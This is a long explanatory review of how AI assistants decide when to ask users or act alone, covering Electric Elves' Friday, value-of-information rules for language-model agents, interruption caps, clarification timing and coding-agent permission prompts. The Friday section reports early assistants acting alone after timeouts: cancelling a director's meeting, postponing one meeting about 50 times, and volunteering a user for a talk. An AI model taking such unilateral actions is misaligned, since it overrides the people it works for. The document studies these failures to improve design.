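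*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) concentrates on the most frequent decision, whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew, while Friday had only clues such as the user's location. Friday could ask through a dialog box, a Palm handheld or a phone, but the user might not answer. LookOut could give up with little harm when a user ignored its question, but if Friday did nothing, the user's colleagues were left waiting at the meeting.

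### The assistants that cancelled meetings

The first version of Friday learned its rules from examples. For each situation, it recorded about a dozen facts and what the user said they wanted. It used these records to build a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an action. Another tree determined whether it asked the user first.

When the rules required Friday to ask its user, it waited indefinitely for an answer, and colleagues who had turned up for the meeting wasted their time. The researchers therefore gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday acted alone. This worked better until they ran the system around the clock. Tambe's Friday then cancelled a meeting with the division director, and Pynadath's cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another Friday postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.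 Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give.

The rules ignored how much worse it is to wrongly cancel a director's meeting than to postpone it. They also treated each postponement as a new decision, so the annoyance of the previous 49 didn't count. Scerri and colleagues thought the trees might eventually have learned to handle such cases, but only with a great deal of training data. They replaced the trees with a calculation of expected utility.

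### Ask, wait, then decide

The new version chose among transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of steps that may hand a decision to someone, take it back, or change the arrangements so that the decision can wait. One is to ask the user, wait five minutes, and then decide alone. Another is to ask, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, and keep waiting.

To find out how long Friday should wait, let *U* be the expected value of the user's decision and *A* that of Friday's own. These values already allow for the chance of a mistake and the harm it would do. Let W(*t*) be the total cost of waiting for a time *t*, *r*(*t*) the probability density of a reply at that time, and S(*T*) the probability that no reply has come by time *T*. The expected utility of "ask, wait until *T*, then act" is

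EU(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *r*(*t*) × (*U* − W(*t*)) d*t* + S(*T*) × (*A* − W(*T*))

The integral covers replies that arrive in time, and the last term covers the cases where Friday has to decide alone. Scerri and colleagues suggest finding the best *T* by differentiating. If *U* and *A* stay constant, the terms containing W(*T*) cancel and leave

EU′(*T*) = *r*(*T*) × (*U* − *A*) − S(*T*) × W′(*T*)

Waiting longer is worthwhile as long as this is positive, which means

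(*r*(*T*) / S(*T*)) × (*U* − *A*) > W′(*T*)

The fraction is the reply rate, or the chance per minute that a user who hasn't yet answered will do so. Friday should keep waiting while the reply rate multiplied by *U* − *A*, the advantage of the user's decision over Friday's, exceeds the rate at which the cost of waiting grows. The rule for delaying an alert until a busy user becomes free has the same form, with the cost of an interruption in place of *U* − *A*.

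Suppose replies arrive at a constant rate of 0.1 per minute, so they take ten minutes on average. If the user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's is worth 6, waiting is better than acting at once while delay lowers utility by less than 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 per minute. If delay lowers utility by 0.2 per minute, waiting until the user replies has an expected utility of 10 − (10 × 0.2) = 8, compared with 6 for acting at once. At 0.6 per minute, waiting has an expected utility of only 4.

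As with bounded deferral, a time limit becomes useful when the cost accelerates, as it does when people are sitting in a meeting room. If the cost per minute starts at zero and rises by 0.02 every minute, it reaches 0.4 after 20 minutes:

| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Decide at once | 6.00 |
| Ask, wait up to 5 minutes, then decide | 7.39 |
| Ask, wait up to 20 minutes, then decide | **8.27** |
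| Ask and wait indefinitely | 8.00 |

The best policy improves on deciding at once by 2.27, so Friday should ask only if the question's burden on the user is less than that. An instant reply would have been worth 4. The difference comes from the possibility of a late reply or none at all, which the hotel calculation at the start did not include.

Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took about five minutes to answer a dialog box at their desks, an hour to answer on the Palm, and two days to decide whether to give a talk. With the same advantage of 4, waiting would be worth up to 0.8 per minute at the desk but only about 0.07 on the Palm. Using the old five-minute limit in every situation was therefore bound to cause trouble. If replies arrive at a constant rate, it would have left Friday deciding alone 37 per cent of the time at the desk and 92 per cent of the time on the Palm.

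### Buying time

Postponing a meeting gives the user longer to answer and keeps colleagues from waiting in the room, but it also disrupts their schedules. In the model, a postponement carries a fixed penalty and moves the clock back, so the penalty for waiting is low again for a while.

In the example above, suppose 20 minutes have passed without a reply. A 15-minute postponement returns the cost of waiting to 0.1 per minute, its level at five minutes. Friday can then wait another 15 minutes before it has to decide. On average this improves the result by about 1.45, so postponing is better than deciding immediately if the postponement's total cost to everyone is less than 1.45.

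Scerri and colleagues found that giving the user more time to reply helps most when the reply rate is neither very high nor very low. A user who normally answers within a minute doesn't need the extra time. If replies take two days on average, one will arrive during an extra 15 minutes only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

Colleagues mind a meeting's third postponement more than its first, so the designers made the model's penalty rise with each postponement. They set it to infinity for the fourth, so Friday could never postpone a meeting four times. The rising penalty also favored one long delay over several short ones.

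### Planning several steps ahead

The stopping rule assumes that the user stays where they are. In practice, someone who isn't answering their Palm may walk back to their desk, where a dialog box would reach them. Friday planned for this with a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. It consists of possible situations, called states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and a reward or cost for each step. The value of a state *s* is

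V(*s*) = max [R(*s*, *a*) + Σ p(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × V(*s′*)]

where R is the immediate reward for action *a*, *s′* is a possible next state, and "max" picks the best action.

Suppose Friday has to decide in five minutes, when its own decision will be worth 6. Waiting until then carries a penalty of 0.5, and a reply worth 10 will arrive in that time with probability 0.39. Waiting is therefore worth 0.39 × 10 + 0.61 × 6 − 0.5, or about 7.1, which is better than deciding now. The program then uses 7.1 as the value of this state when it works out what to do five minutes earlier.

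Friday's model had about 2,800 states for each meeting, covering the time, the user's location, any reply and earlier postponements. The result was a complete set of instructions, such as "ask now; if there is no answer and the user is still away, postpone by 15 minutes". Scerri and colleagues also calculated the expected utility of simple strategies for users who stayed in one place:

| Situation | Decide alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide |
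|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 |
| Small meeting, user away | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 |
| Large meeting, user in office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.7 |
| Large meeting, user away | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 |

The user takes an active part in the small meeting and a passive one in the large meeting. Asking first gains nothing when the user is away from a large meeting. The huge losses in the middle column come from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, which lets a few very late replies dominate the average. Nobody measured that growth, and a loss of seven trillion is implausible for any meeting. The conclusion that Friday shouldn't wait indefinitely is still reasonable, because it doesn't depend on losses that large.

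As the penalty for rescheduling a meeting increased, the number of states in which Friday asked its user rose and then fell. When the penalty was low, Friday could safely decide alone, and when it was very high, leaving the meeting where it was was clearly the better choice. Raising the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting had a similar effect, because waiting for the user's answer eventually did too much harm. In the hotel example, higher stakes always strengthened the case for asking, but there the answer came at once.

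Users could also forbid or require particular actions, whatever their expected utility. Some told Friday never to move a meeting to lunchtime, and others insisted that it ask them in certain situations. People find such rules much easier to state than a reply rate or the value of a decision.

### Seven months of use

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were late or didn't take place as planned, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes without the user's help. According to Scerri and colleagues, the new version never repeated the old one's serious errors. Its mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. People sent very few emails about delayed meetings.

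This is stronger evidence than a demonstration, since people relied on the assistants for months of real work. But the users belonged to the research group that built the system, and there was no comparison group. Without one, it is hard to tell whether half of the meetings would have changed anyway or whether people postponed more because the assistants made it easy. The paper also doesn't report how often Friday's decisions were right or how much time it saved.

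Some users started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and moved the meeting, so users and the assistant were adapting to each other. Users also felt they had less privacy, because Friday posted their locations on a web page. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a later account, includes privacy and social norms among the project's main lessons.

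The full planning model wasn't always necessary. Friday also helped choose speakers for research talks by collecting bids from other people's assistants, then either picking a speaker or leaving the choice to the group's leader. Because the circumstances hardly changed from one talk to the next, the researchers could replace the planning model with three lines of code for "ask, then decide". On records of three past auctions, the three-line version chose closing times within a few hours of the planning model's.

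Scerri and colleagues point out that their model considers one decision at a time. If an assistant sends its user ten questions, each one should lower the reply rate for the others. They also suggest letting the agent make a decision that the user can reverse later. If this raised the value of Friday's decision from 6 to 9 in the earlier example, waiting would be worthwhile only if the loss from delay were below 0.1 per minute, instead of 0.4.

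### People who choose not to answer

Someone may also see a question and decide that it isn't worth answering. Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2013), in *Modeling Information Exchange Opportunities for Effective Human-Computer Teamwork*, studied this with a game in which a person and a program each chased a moving target on a board. The program couldn't see its own target, but once per game it could ask the person where the target was. If the person answered, both players lost a move. The players shared a score, so the person should have answered whenever doing so raised the expected total.

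The 26 participants played 540 games with a partner the researchers described as a computer and 228 with one they described as a person. In fact, the partner was always the same program. The table shows how often people agreed to answer in rounds 3, 5 and 7 of a ten-round game:

| Expected change in joint score | "Computer" partner | "Human" partner |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 16%, 16%, 41% | 0%, 11%, 44% |
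| +1.0 | 27%, 70%, 81% | 72%, 94%, 100% |
| +3.5 | 91%, 97%, 79% | 91%, 94%, 88% |
| +6.0 | 91%, 95%, 95% | 100%, 88%, 100% |

People answered most questions when answering clearly helped, whether they thought a person or a computer was asking. When the gain was small, they were much less willing to help a computer than a person. They also gave too much weight to their own part of the score, even though the researchers paid them based on the total. This helps explain why they became more willing to answer questions with a small gain later in the game, when stopping hurt their own task less.

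Kamar and colleagues then trained a program to predict the responses. Its best version was right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for assuming that people accept every beneficial request. The experiment shows that an agent can overestimate its chance of an answer by assuming that people will help whenever it benefits the team. However, the improvement was modest, and a board game leaves out many reasons people might ignore a question at work.

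A user's possible unwillingness to answer also changes how long an agent should wait. Suppose seven users in ten will answer, after ten minutes on average, and the other three never will. Each minute of waiting loses 0.2 in value, and the user's decision is still worth 4 more than the agent's. At first the overall reply rate is 0.07 per minute, so the expected gain from waiting is 0.28 per minute and the agent should wait. After about eight and a half minutes of silence, the user is equally likely to be slow or unwilling. The reply rate has fallen to 0.05, so the expected gain only equals the loss of 0.2 per minute, and the agent should decide alone. If everyone were willing to answer, the agent should wait indefinitely with the same values.

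A mobile robot can also look for someone else. Rosenthal and Veloso, in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, consider a robot that needs someone to press a lift button when nobody is nearby. It can wait, or it can travel to an office and interrupt the person working there. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, separate how helpful a person generally is from the circumstances in which the robot asks. If someone refuses because they are busy, the robot can try them again later, but if they rarely help anyone, it should ask someone else.

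## Language-model agents: deciding whether and when to ask a question

LookOut asked about one kind of task and Friday about a few, so their designers could list the possible goals and answers in advance. Nobody can do this for an agent that accepts any request in plain language. Someone who types "book a flight to London" leaves out the budget, the departure time and whether a stopover is acceptable, so the agent has to guess or ask. But the agent's language model can generate possible interpretations of a request and estimate how likely each one is. A value-of-information calculation needs those inputs, and in 2026 several groups tried to use them.

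### Calculating the value of a question

*Value of Information: A Framework for Human-Agent Communication* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) describes an agent that calculates the value of information before asking each question. The language model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, then drafts a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. For each question, it predicts what the user would answer under each possibility. It then adds each predicted answer to the conversation and estimates the probabilities again.

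Let *b* be the current probabilities and V(*b*) the expected utility of the best action under them. The net value of a question *q* is

NetVoI(*q*) = Σ p(*y* | *q*, *b*) × V(*b*ʸ) − V(*b*) − *c*

where *y* is a possible answer, *b*ʸ is the set of probabilities after that answer, and *c* is the price of a question. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, reads the real answer and starts again. When no question has a positive net value, it acts.

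Suppose a medical program gives a stomach bug a probability of 0.5, appendicitis 0.3 and a food intolerance 0.2, and a correct diagnosis has a utility of 10. Diagnosing a stomach bug now has an expected utility of 5. A question that separates appendicitis from the other two raises this to 10 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 8, so the answer is worth 3. A question that separates the food intolerance from the other two raises it to 7, so the answer is worth 2. If the program were guessing among three animals with the same probabilities, and a correct guess had a utility of 1, the two answers would be worth 0.3 and 0.2. If asking a question reduced utility by 0.25, either question would be worth asking about the illness, but only the first would be worth asking about the animal.

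Dong and colleagues tested the agent on four tasks. It guessed which of 100 animals the other player had in mind, for a reward of 1, and identified which of 15 diseases a patient had, for a reward of 10. It also predicted which of three flights a traveller would choose, given five of their earlier choices. In the fourth task, it shopped on a simulated website after the researchers removed details such as size and colour from the request. They used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

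They compared the method with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, or asked whenever they felt unsure. Another agent kept asking until its confidence passed a threshold, and the researchers tried several thresholds to find the best. The net-value agent matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The table shows GPT-4.1's results on animals and diseases. The scores correspond to ten animal games plus one diagnosis, minus the price of the questions:

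| Method | Animals right | Diagnoses right | Questions per animal | Questions per diagnosis | Score at 0.01 a question | Score at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 1% | 6% | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 59% | 65% | 8.5 | 6.5 | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Always ask 10 | 60% | 78% | 10 | 10 | 12.70 | 8.30 |
| Always ask 20 (10 for diagnoses) | 87% | 78% | 20 | 10 | **14.40** | 6.00 |
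| Net value | 76% | 78% | 11.8 | 8.1 | 14.14 | **9.10** |

When the penalty for asking a question was close to zero, the net-value calculation scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. Dong and colleagues emphasise this comparison, but an agent that asked as many questions as it could did slightly better than both, with 14.40. The calculation was more useful when the penalty was larger, scoring 9.10 against 6.00 for the agent that always asked the most.

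The net-value agent clearly lost twice, both times with Gemini 2.5 Flash at the highest penalties per question. At a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38, while an agent using a 50 per cent confidence threshold scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate estimates, the net-value agent should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, because it asks only when the estimated value of the answer exceeds the penalty. The model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

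Two dialogues show how the net-value rule differs from a confidence threshold. In the animal game, the net-value agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, although it was only 55 per cent confident. An agent waiting for 90 per cent confidence would have reached the same answer after 17 questions. In the medical task, the net-value agent asked 13 questions and gave the right diagnosis, while the threshold agent reached 90 per cent after nine and gave a wrong one. Howard had argued in 1966 that the value of information depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty.

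### What the calculation leaves out

The method has no confidence threshold to tune, but someone still has to set the rewards and the penalty for asking a question. The researchers gave the agent exact values for both, with a diagnosis worth ten times as much as an animal. An agent booking a real flight would have to estimate how much a bad departure time matters to the particular traveller.

The model also supplies the probabilities. Dong and colleagues found them reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diseases, where errors matter more. Because the same model simulates the answers, an error about how patients describe appendicitis could distort both the current estimate and the predicted benefit of asking.

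The calculation evaluates only one question at a time, which can make an agent stop too early. Suppose one illness has a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, a correct diagnosis is worth 10, and each question carries a penalty of 0.05 and points to the right illness three times in four. No single answer would change the diagnosis, so the agent assigns the first question no value and never asks it. But two answers in a row pointing to the rarer illness would change the diagnosis. If the answers are independent given the illness, two questions together are worth about 0.63, far more than their combined penalty of 0.10.

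The penalty per question is also constant, so the rule treats a twentieth question as no more of a burden on the user than the first. Dong and colleagues chose a constant penalty for simplicity, and note that the rule would work with another penalty function. Scerri and colleagues had already given Friday rising penalties for repeated postponements.

### PRISM and unrequested help

The same reasoning applies when an agent wonders whether to offer help. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, published a system in February that estimates two probabilities: that the user needs help, *n*, and that they would accept an offer, *a*. A false alarm, meaning an offer the user rejects, costs *F*. Missed help, meaning silence when the user needed help and would have accepted it, costs *M*. The expected costs are

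offering: (1 − *a*) × *F*

staying silent: *a* × *n* × *M*

PRISM should offer help when the first cost is no greater than the second. Setting them equal and solving for *a* gives the threshold

*a*\* = *F* / (*F* + *n* × *M*)

This is LookOut's formula, with *F* as the harm from an unwanted action and *n* × *M* as the benefit of a wanted one. If failing to give needed help is twice as bad as a false alarm, and the user needs help with probability 0.9, PRISM should offer it when the chance of acceptance is at least 0.36. If the probability of need is 0.2, the required chance rises to 0.71. When an estimate falls close to the threshold, PRISM runs a slower round of reasoning that takes more computation, which happened in about 11 per cent of cases.

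Multiplying *a* by *n* assumes that needing help doesn't affect whether someone accepts it, but people who are stuck are probably more willing to accept. If both probabilities are 0.5 and users accept exactly when they need help, the chance of missed help is 0.5, but the formula uses 0.25. The derivation also assigns no penalty to an accepted offer that the user didn't need, even though the user had to stop and read it.

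A more serious problem is that one version of the formula in the paper is upside down. An appendix gives the threshold as *n* × *M* / (*F* + *n* × *M*) and states that all the reported results used this version:

| Probability that help is needed | Threshold from the derivation | Threshold in the program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The program therefore required more confidence when the user's need was greater, so its results can't be evidence for the derived rule, though they are otherwise good. On 233 recorded clips of people coding, writing and doing everyday tasks, 23 per cent of PRISM's offers were false alarms, compared with 50 per cent for an earlier specialised agent. Three language models judged by majority vote whether the user needed and would accept help. On a sample of 229 events, their verdicts matched seven volunteers'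 89 per cent of the time.

Much of the improvement may come from PRISM's training. When Fu and colleagues tested the same base model without that training, it caught 92 per cent of the chances to help with a fixed threshold of 0.5, but only 72 per cent, with more false alarms, when the threshold varied with need. They attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities. If this test also used the inverted formula, that error is another likely cause, because it would have made the agent least willing to help the users who most needed it.

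### Interruption budgets

A designer who doesn't trust a model's estimates can simply limit how often it asks. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested such interruption budgets, which cap the number of optional questions an agent may ask in one task. They also wanted a measure of what questions cost the user, since asking a customer to confirm their only order is more irritating than asking which replacement they would like. Their formula for the attention cost of a conversation is

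*A* = Σ [1 + (1 − *r* / 20) + (1 − *v* / 10)]

The sum runs over the optional questions. For each question, *r* rates how easy it is to read, from 0 to 20, and *v* rates how worthwhile it is, from 0 to 10. A question is worthwhile if the agent needs the answer, the user can give it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or look it up. If *r* is 16 and *v* is 8, the penalty for the question is 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. The worst possible question has a penalty of 3.

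A language model supplied the ratings, and two human annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations to test the measure. When both conversations in a pair had the same number of questions, the annotators picked the one with the higher attention cost as more tiring in 75 per cent of the answers that named one. The worth of the questions, *v*, predicted their choices almost as well by itself, agreeing 74 per cent of the time. Readability alone agreed 57 per cent of the time, which was not reliably better than chance, but this was a weak test because the pairs differed little in readability.

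Zhang and colleagues then gave eight language models customer-service tasks in retail, air travel, telecoms and online shopping. Another model played the customer, starting with a vague request and revealing preferences only when asked. Without a cap, the agents asked an average of 2.8 optional questions per conversation:

| Cap on questions | Attention cost saved | Task reward (0 to 100) | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
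|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | – | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| 2 | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| 1 | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| 0 | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |

Caps of one to three questions reduced the attention cost by 36 to 73 per cent and kept 86 to 94 per cent of the reward. The reward percentages overstate how well the caps work, because agents that asked nothing already earned 35.4 points. Asking without a cap added 14 points, and a one-question cap lost half of that gain.

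Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much users value their attention. Questions beyond a three-question cap added about 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention. A user who would give up more than that to save one unit is better off with the cap, while anyone who cares more about getting the task right should let the agent keep asking. Zhang and colleagues don't specify how much reward a unit of attention is worth, which seems right given how unreliable people's stated prices for interruptions can be.

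The average also combines very different results across tasks. In online shopping, a one-message cap kept 93 per cent of the gain from asking, because an agent could request the size, colour and price limit together. In the other three areas it kept only 20 to 35 per cent. Capping messages encourages agents to combine questions in this way. Under the one-message cap, 64 per cent of messages contained more than one question, compared with 53 per cent without a cap.

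Some models gained far more from each question than others. In the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A single limit for every model would therefore hold back the models that use questions well. With an illustrative penalty of three points per unit, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one.

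### Choosing which questions to spend

A cap doesn't determine which questions an agent asks. Zhang and colleagues also tested agents that checked each draft question against a record of what the user had already said. At the same caps, this reduced the attention cost by another 13 per cent and lowered the reward by 0.8 points. The agents dropped 20 per cent of their least worthwhile questions but only 5 per cent of their best. When they reviewed their questions without the record, they dropped good and bad ones alike.

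In the shopping tasks, the review often blocked a question because the product page listed the available options. But the agent couldn't learn from a list of waist sizes which one the shopper wore. Of 3,499 blocked drafts, 95 per cent concerned something that the shopper knew and had not yet revealed. When the researchers required a specific reason for each block, the reward in these tasks rose by 5.2 points on the three models they tested.

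Instructing agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention cost by only 16 per cent. An adaptation of Dong and colleagues' rule had a higher attention cost than unlimited asking, 30.7 against 29.5 (on a scale where 100 stands for 15 units), and earned two points less reward.

This seems to contradict the January results, but the two rules differ in important ways:

| | Original rule | Adapted version |
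|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | Expected gain in utility | Expected gain in the probability of the likeliest interpretation |
| What it compares this with | A price in the same units as the reward | A fixed 0.27 |
| Which requests it checks | All questions | Clarifications, but not confirmations or suggestions |
| What happens to a poor question | The agent doesn't ask it | After two failed revisions, the agent sends it anyway in three of the four areas |

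The adapted version does not account for the stakes. If two readings of a request are equally likely and the answer will settle which is right, the probability of the likeliest reading rises by 0.5, which exceeds 0.27 whether a mistake would make the customer lose a flight or a few cents. Zhang and colleagues may have had little choice, since their agents had no table of what each outcome was worth to the customer.

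The test saved nothing because it was loosely enforced. About 82 per cent of the best questions the model could find passed, and a question that failed could still reach the user. The model typically estimated that a question would raise the probability by 0.45, but its estimates did not correlate with the separate judge's assessments of how worthwhile the questions were.

Stricter enforcement reduced the number of questions without making them better. In a follow-up with three models, the researchers raised the threshold and refused every draft that failed. Questions per conversation fell from 3.4 to 1.7 or 0.4, depending on the threshold, but at equal attention cost the agents earned 3 to 4 points less than agents with a simple cap. Agents that combined the adapted rule with a cap still earned 4.6 points less.

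Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't test the original rule in its own setting. It does expose a difficulty that the original rule would also face in customer service. A calculation can rank questions only as well as the model can predict what they will achieve, and in these conversations the predictions were useless for ranking.

### How an answer loses value

Dong's agents did nothing between questions except ask the next one, so the timing of an answer hardly mattered. An agent that edits files or builds a report keeps working, and later steps may rest on a mistaken assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, published in May, give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions on a table of calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal ones. They propose that the value of a clarification at time *t* has an upper limit:

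VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(*t*))

C(*t*) is the fraction of the actions so far that depend on the missing information. If the answer was worth 10 at the start and six of the agent's first ten actions relied on a guess, it is now worth at most 4. The reasoning is that the agent can't undo those six actions.

The idea is sensible, but the definition of C is flawed. If the first action of a 50-action task depends on the missing fact, C is 1 and the formula gives the answer no value, even though 49 actions remain. If the next nine actions don't depend on it, C falls to 0.1 and the limit rises again. Measuring dependent actions as a fraction of the whole task would avoid this. An agent can also often redo its work, in which case the answer's value drops only by the effort of repeating those steps.

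To measure how much value an answer loses when it arrives later, Gulati and colleagues took 84 tasks from which other researchers had removed some information. They switched off the agents' ability to ask and supplied the missing fact in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the number of actions the same model normally needed with full instructions. They could therefore measure the effect of timing separately from whether an agent notices that it needs an answer.

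They ran four models more than 6,000 times on short tool-use tasks, simulated office work and software repairs. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, with the number of combinations of task and model in brackets:

| When the agent got the missing fact | Goal, tool use (18) | Data source, tool use (28) | Goal, software repair (21) | Goal, office work (65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
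| In the original instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| At 10% | **0.78** | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| At 70% | **0.39** | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

In the tool-use tasks, an agent that learned the goal 10 per cent of the way through did almost as well as one that had known it from the start. By 70 per cent, the information no longer helped. The drop in success rate from 0.78 to 0.39 is imprecise because it reflects a fall from 14 successes out of 18 to 7. Learning the data source early mattered less, because agents could search a database and sometimes find the right table themselves.

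The other tasks don't show the same steep decline. In software repair, learning the goal 90 per cent of the way through the task still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. The office tasks were so hard that the agents usually failed even with full instructions, so those results provide little evidence about timing. Gulati and colleagues write that any clarification in the second half of a task is worse than none, but their software results contradict this. The evidence better supports the narrower rule of settling the goal before starting work that would be hard to redo.

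Three models also decided for themselves when to ask, in 300 sessions of office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43 per cent of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude, which is too late to help much with a missing goal if the tool-use results apply here. The instructions warned that critical information might be missing and told the models to ask for it, so the questions weren't entirely unprompted. Newer models have superseded all three, so these rates may not describe current agents.

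### Asking while carrying on with the work

An agent can ask a question early without delaying the start of the task, because it can work on whatever doesn't depend on the answer while it waits. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can do this and can also search for the missing fact itself. If a search turns up the answer first, the agent withdraws its question. Their model has separate penalties for notifying the user, for the time the user spends answering, and for finishing late.

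In their model, an agent with other work to do can finish sooner by asking its question early. Suppose an agent has five hours of independent work, and there is a one-in-five chance each hour that the user sees and answers its question. If the agent finishes that work before asking, the whole task takes ten hours on average. If it asks first and works while it waits, the average falls to about 6.6 hours, and the user still answers only one question. An agent that stopped working until the user answered would lose this advantage.

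Each failed search weakens the case for searching again, and at some point asking the user becomes the better choice. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the answer is in the agent's files, and each search has a 0.5 probability of finding it if it is there. The first search succeeds with probability 0.3. The probability falls to 0.21 after one failure, 0.14 after two, and 0.08 after three, because each failure makes it more likely that only the user knows the answer.

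When several agents work for the same person, answering one delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that, as a result, no method that ranks each agent's question separately can always be optimal. In 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, a method that also estimated how much each pair of tasks would delay one another came within 0.07 per cent of the lowest possible cost on average. Its cost was 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three common rules for deciding when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that each agent knows its chances of finding the information itself, though real agents would have to estimate those chances.

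### Combining value, number and timing

Dong and colleagues offer good evidence for calculating a question's value when an agent knows the possible outcomes and what they are worth. That information is rarely available in customer service, where Zhang and colleagues found that simple caps on questions worked better than a flawed estimate of value. But a cap counts a question about the goal the same whether the agent asks it at the start or near the end, and Gulati and colleagues found that asking at the start can be far more useful.

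A designer could combine the three by multiplying the initial value of an answer by the share that is still recoverable, subtracting the burden of the question, and keeping a cap in case the estimates are wrong. None of the three studies tested such a combination. In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal at 10 per cent raised the success rate by 0.38 compared with never learning it, and learning it at 30 per cent raised the rate by 0.10. If a success is worth 10 and the burden of a question is 2, the agent should ask at the earlier point, where the answer is worth 3.8, but not at the later point, where it is worth 1.0.

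None of these studies had people answer an agent's questions while doing their own work, either. Dong and colleagues used benchmark games and records, Gulati and colleagues inserted prepared messages, and Zhang and colleagues had a language model play the customers. A simulated customer doesn't leave a question unanswered for an hour, as Friday's users might, or decide that helping a computer isn't worth the effort. The human evidence comes from annotators who read finished conversations. They can judge whether a question looks tiresome, but it doesn't interrupt their own work. Kapoor and Horvitz's field study was a more realistic test of interruption than any of these.

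The simulated customer's instructions also affected the results. With a budget of one question, reviewing questions against a record of the user's answers raised GPT-6-Astra's reward by 11.7 points when customers revealed only what the model asked for. The same review lowered the reward by 2.5 points when Zhang and colleagues restored the benchmark's original instructions. It isn't clear which simulated customer behaves more like a real one. *Proactive Service Agents* similarly warns that accuracy on recorded data doesn't predict whether systems that offer help will benefit users in practice.

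The budgets also did not count requests that an agent's rules require, such as checking a customer's identity or confirming a change before making it. Agents made about 3.7 of these requests per conversation, more than the number of optional questions they asked without a cap. If each required request takes one unit of the user's attention, the savings fall from 73 to 38 per cent with a cap of one question, from 52 to 27 per cent with a cap of two, and from 36 to 17 per cent with a cap of three.

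## Permission prompts in coding agents: when interruptions are too frequent

Coding agents ask for confirmation far more often than these customer-service agents did. Most ask permission before certain actions because they write and run software on the user's own computer, where a wrong command can delete files or expose passwords. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found such prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined, and noted that a single request to reorganise some code can trigger dozens. Millions of people use these products, so permission prompts are a large natural experiment in what happens when a system interrupts its users too often.

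### What a permission prompt asks

A typical prompt shows a command that the agent is about to run and lets the user allow it once, always allow actions of that kind, or refuse. The agent halts until the user answers.

Permission prompts often fail to tell users what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, after a user asked it to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a chain of shell commands to check whether the file existed, make the replacement and search for the result, all of which one English sentence would have described. Short commands can be just as uninformative, because they may run a program whose contents the prompt doesn't show.

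When a user ignored one of Friday's questions, Friday could detect that it had no answer. A coding agent can't distinguish a considered "yes" from one clicked just to close the prompt. If a user always clicks "yes", the answers give the agent no information, and asking only delays what it would have done anyway.

### Why people stop reading

Almost all prompts concern something harmless. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of them. Users refuse only about one prompt in 33, so reading the next one rarely seems worth the effort. The approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since a careful reader would also approve 97 per cent if that many commands were safe.

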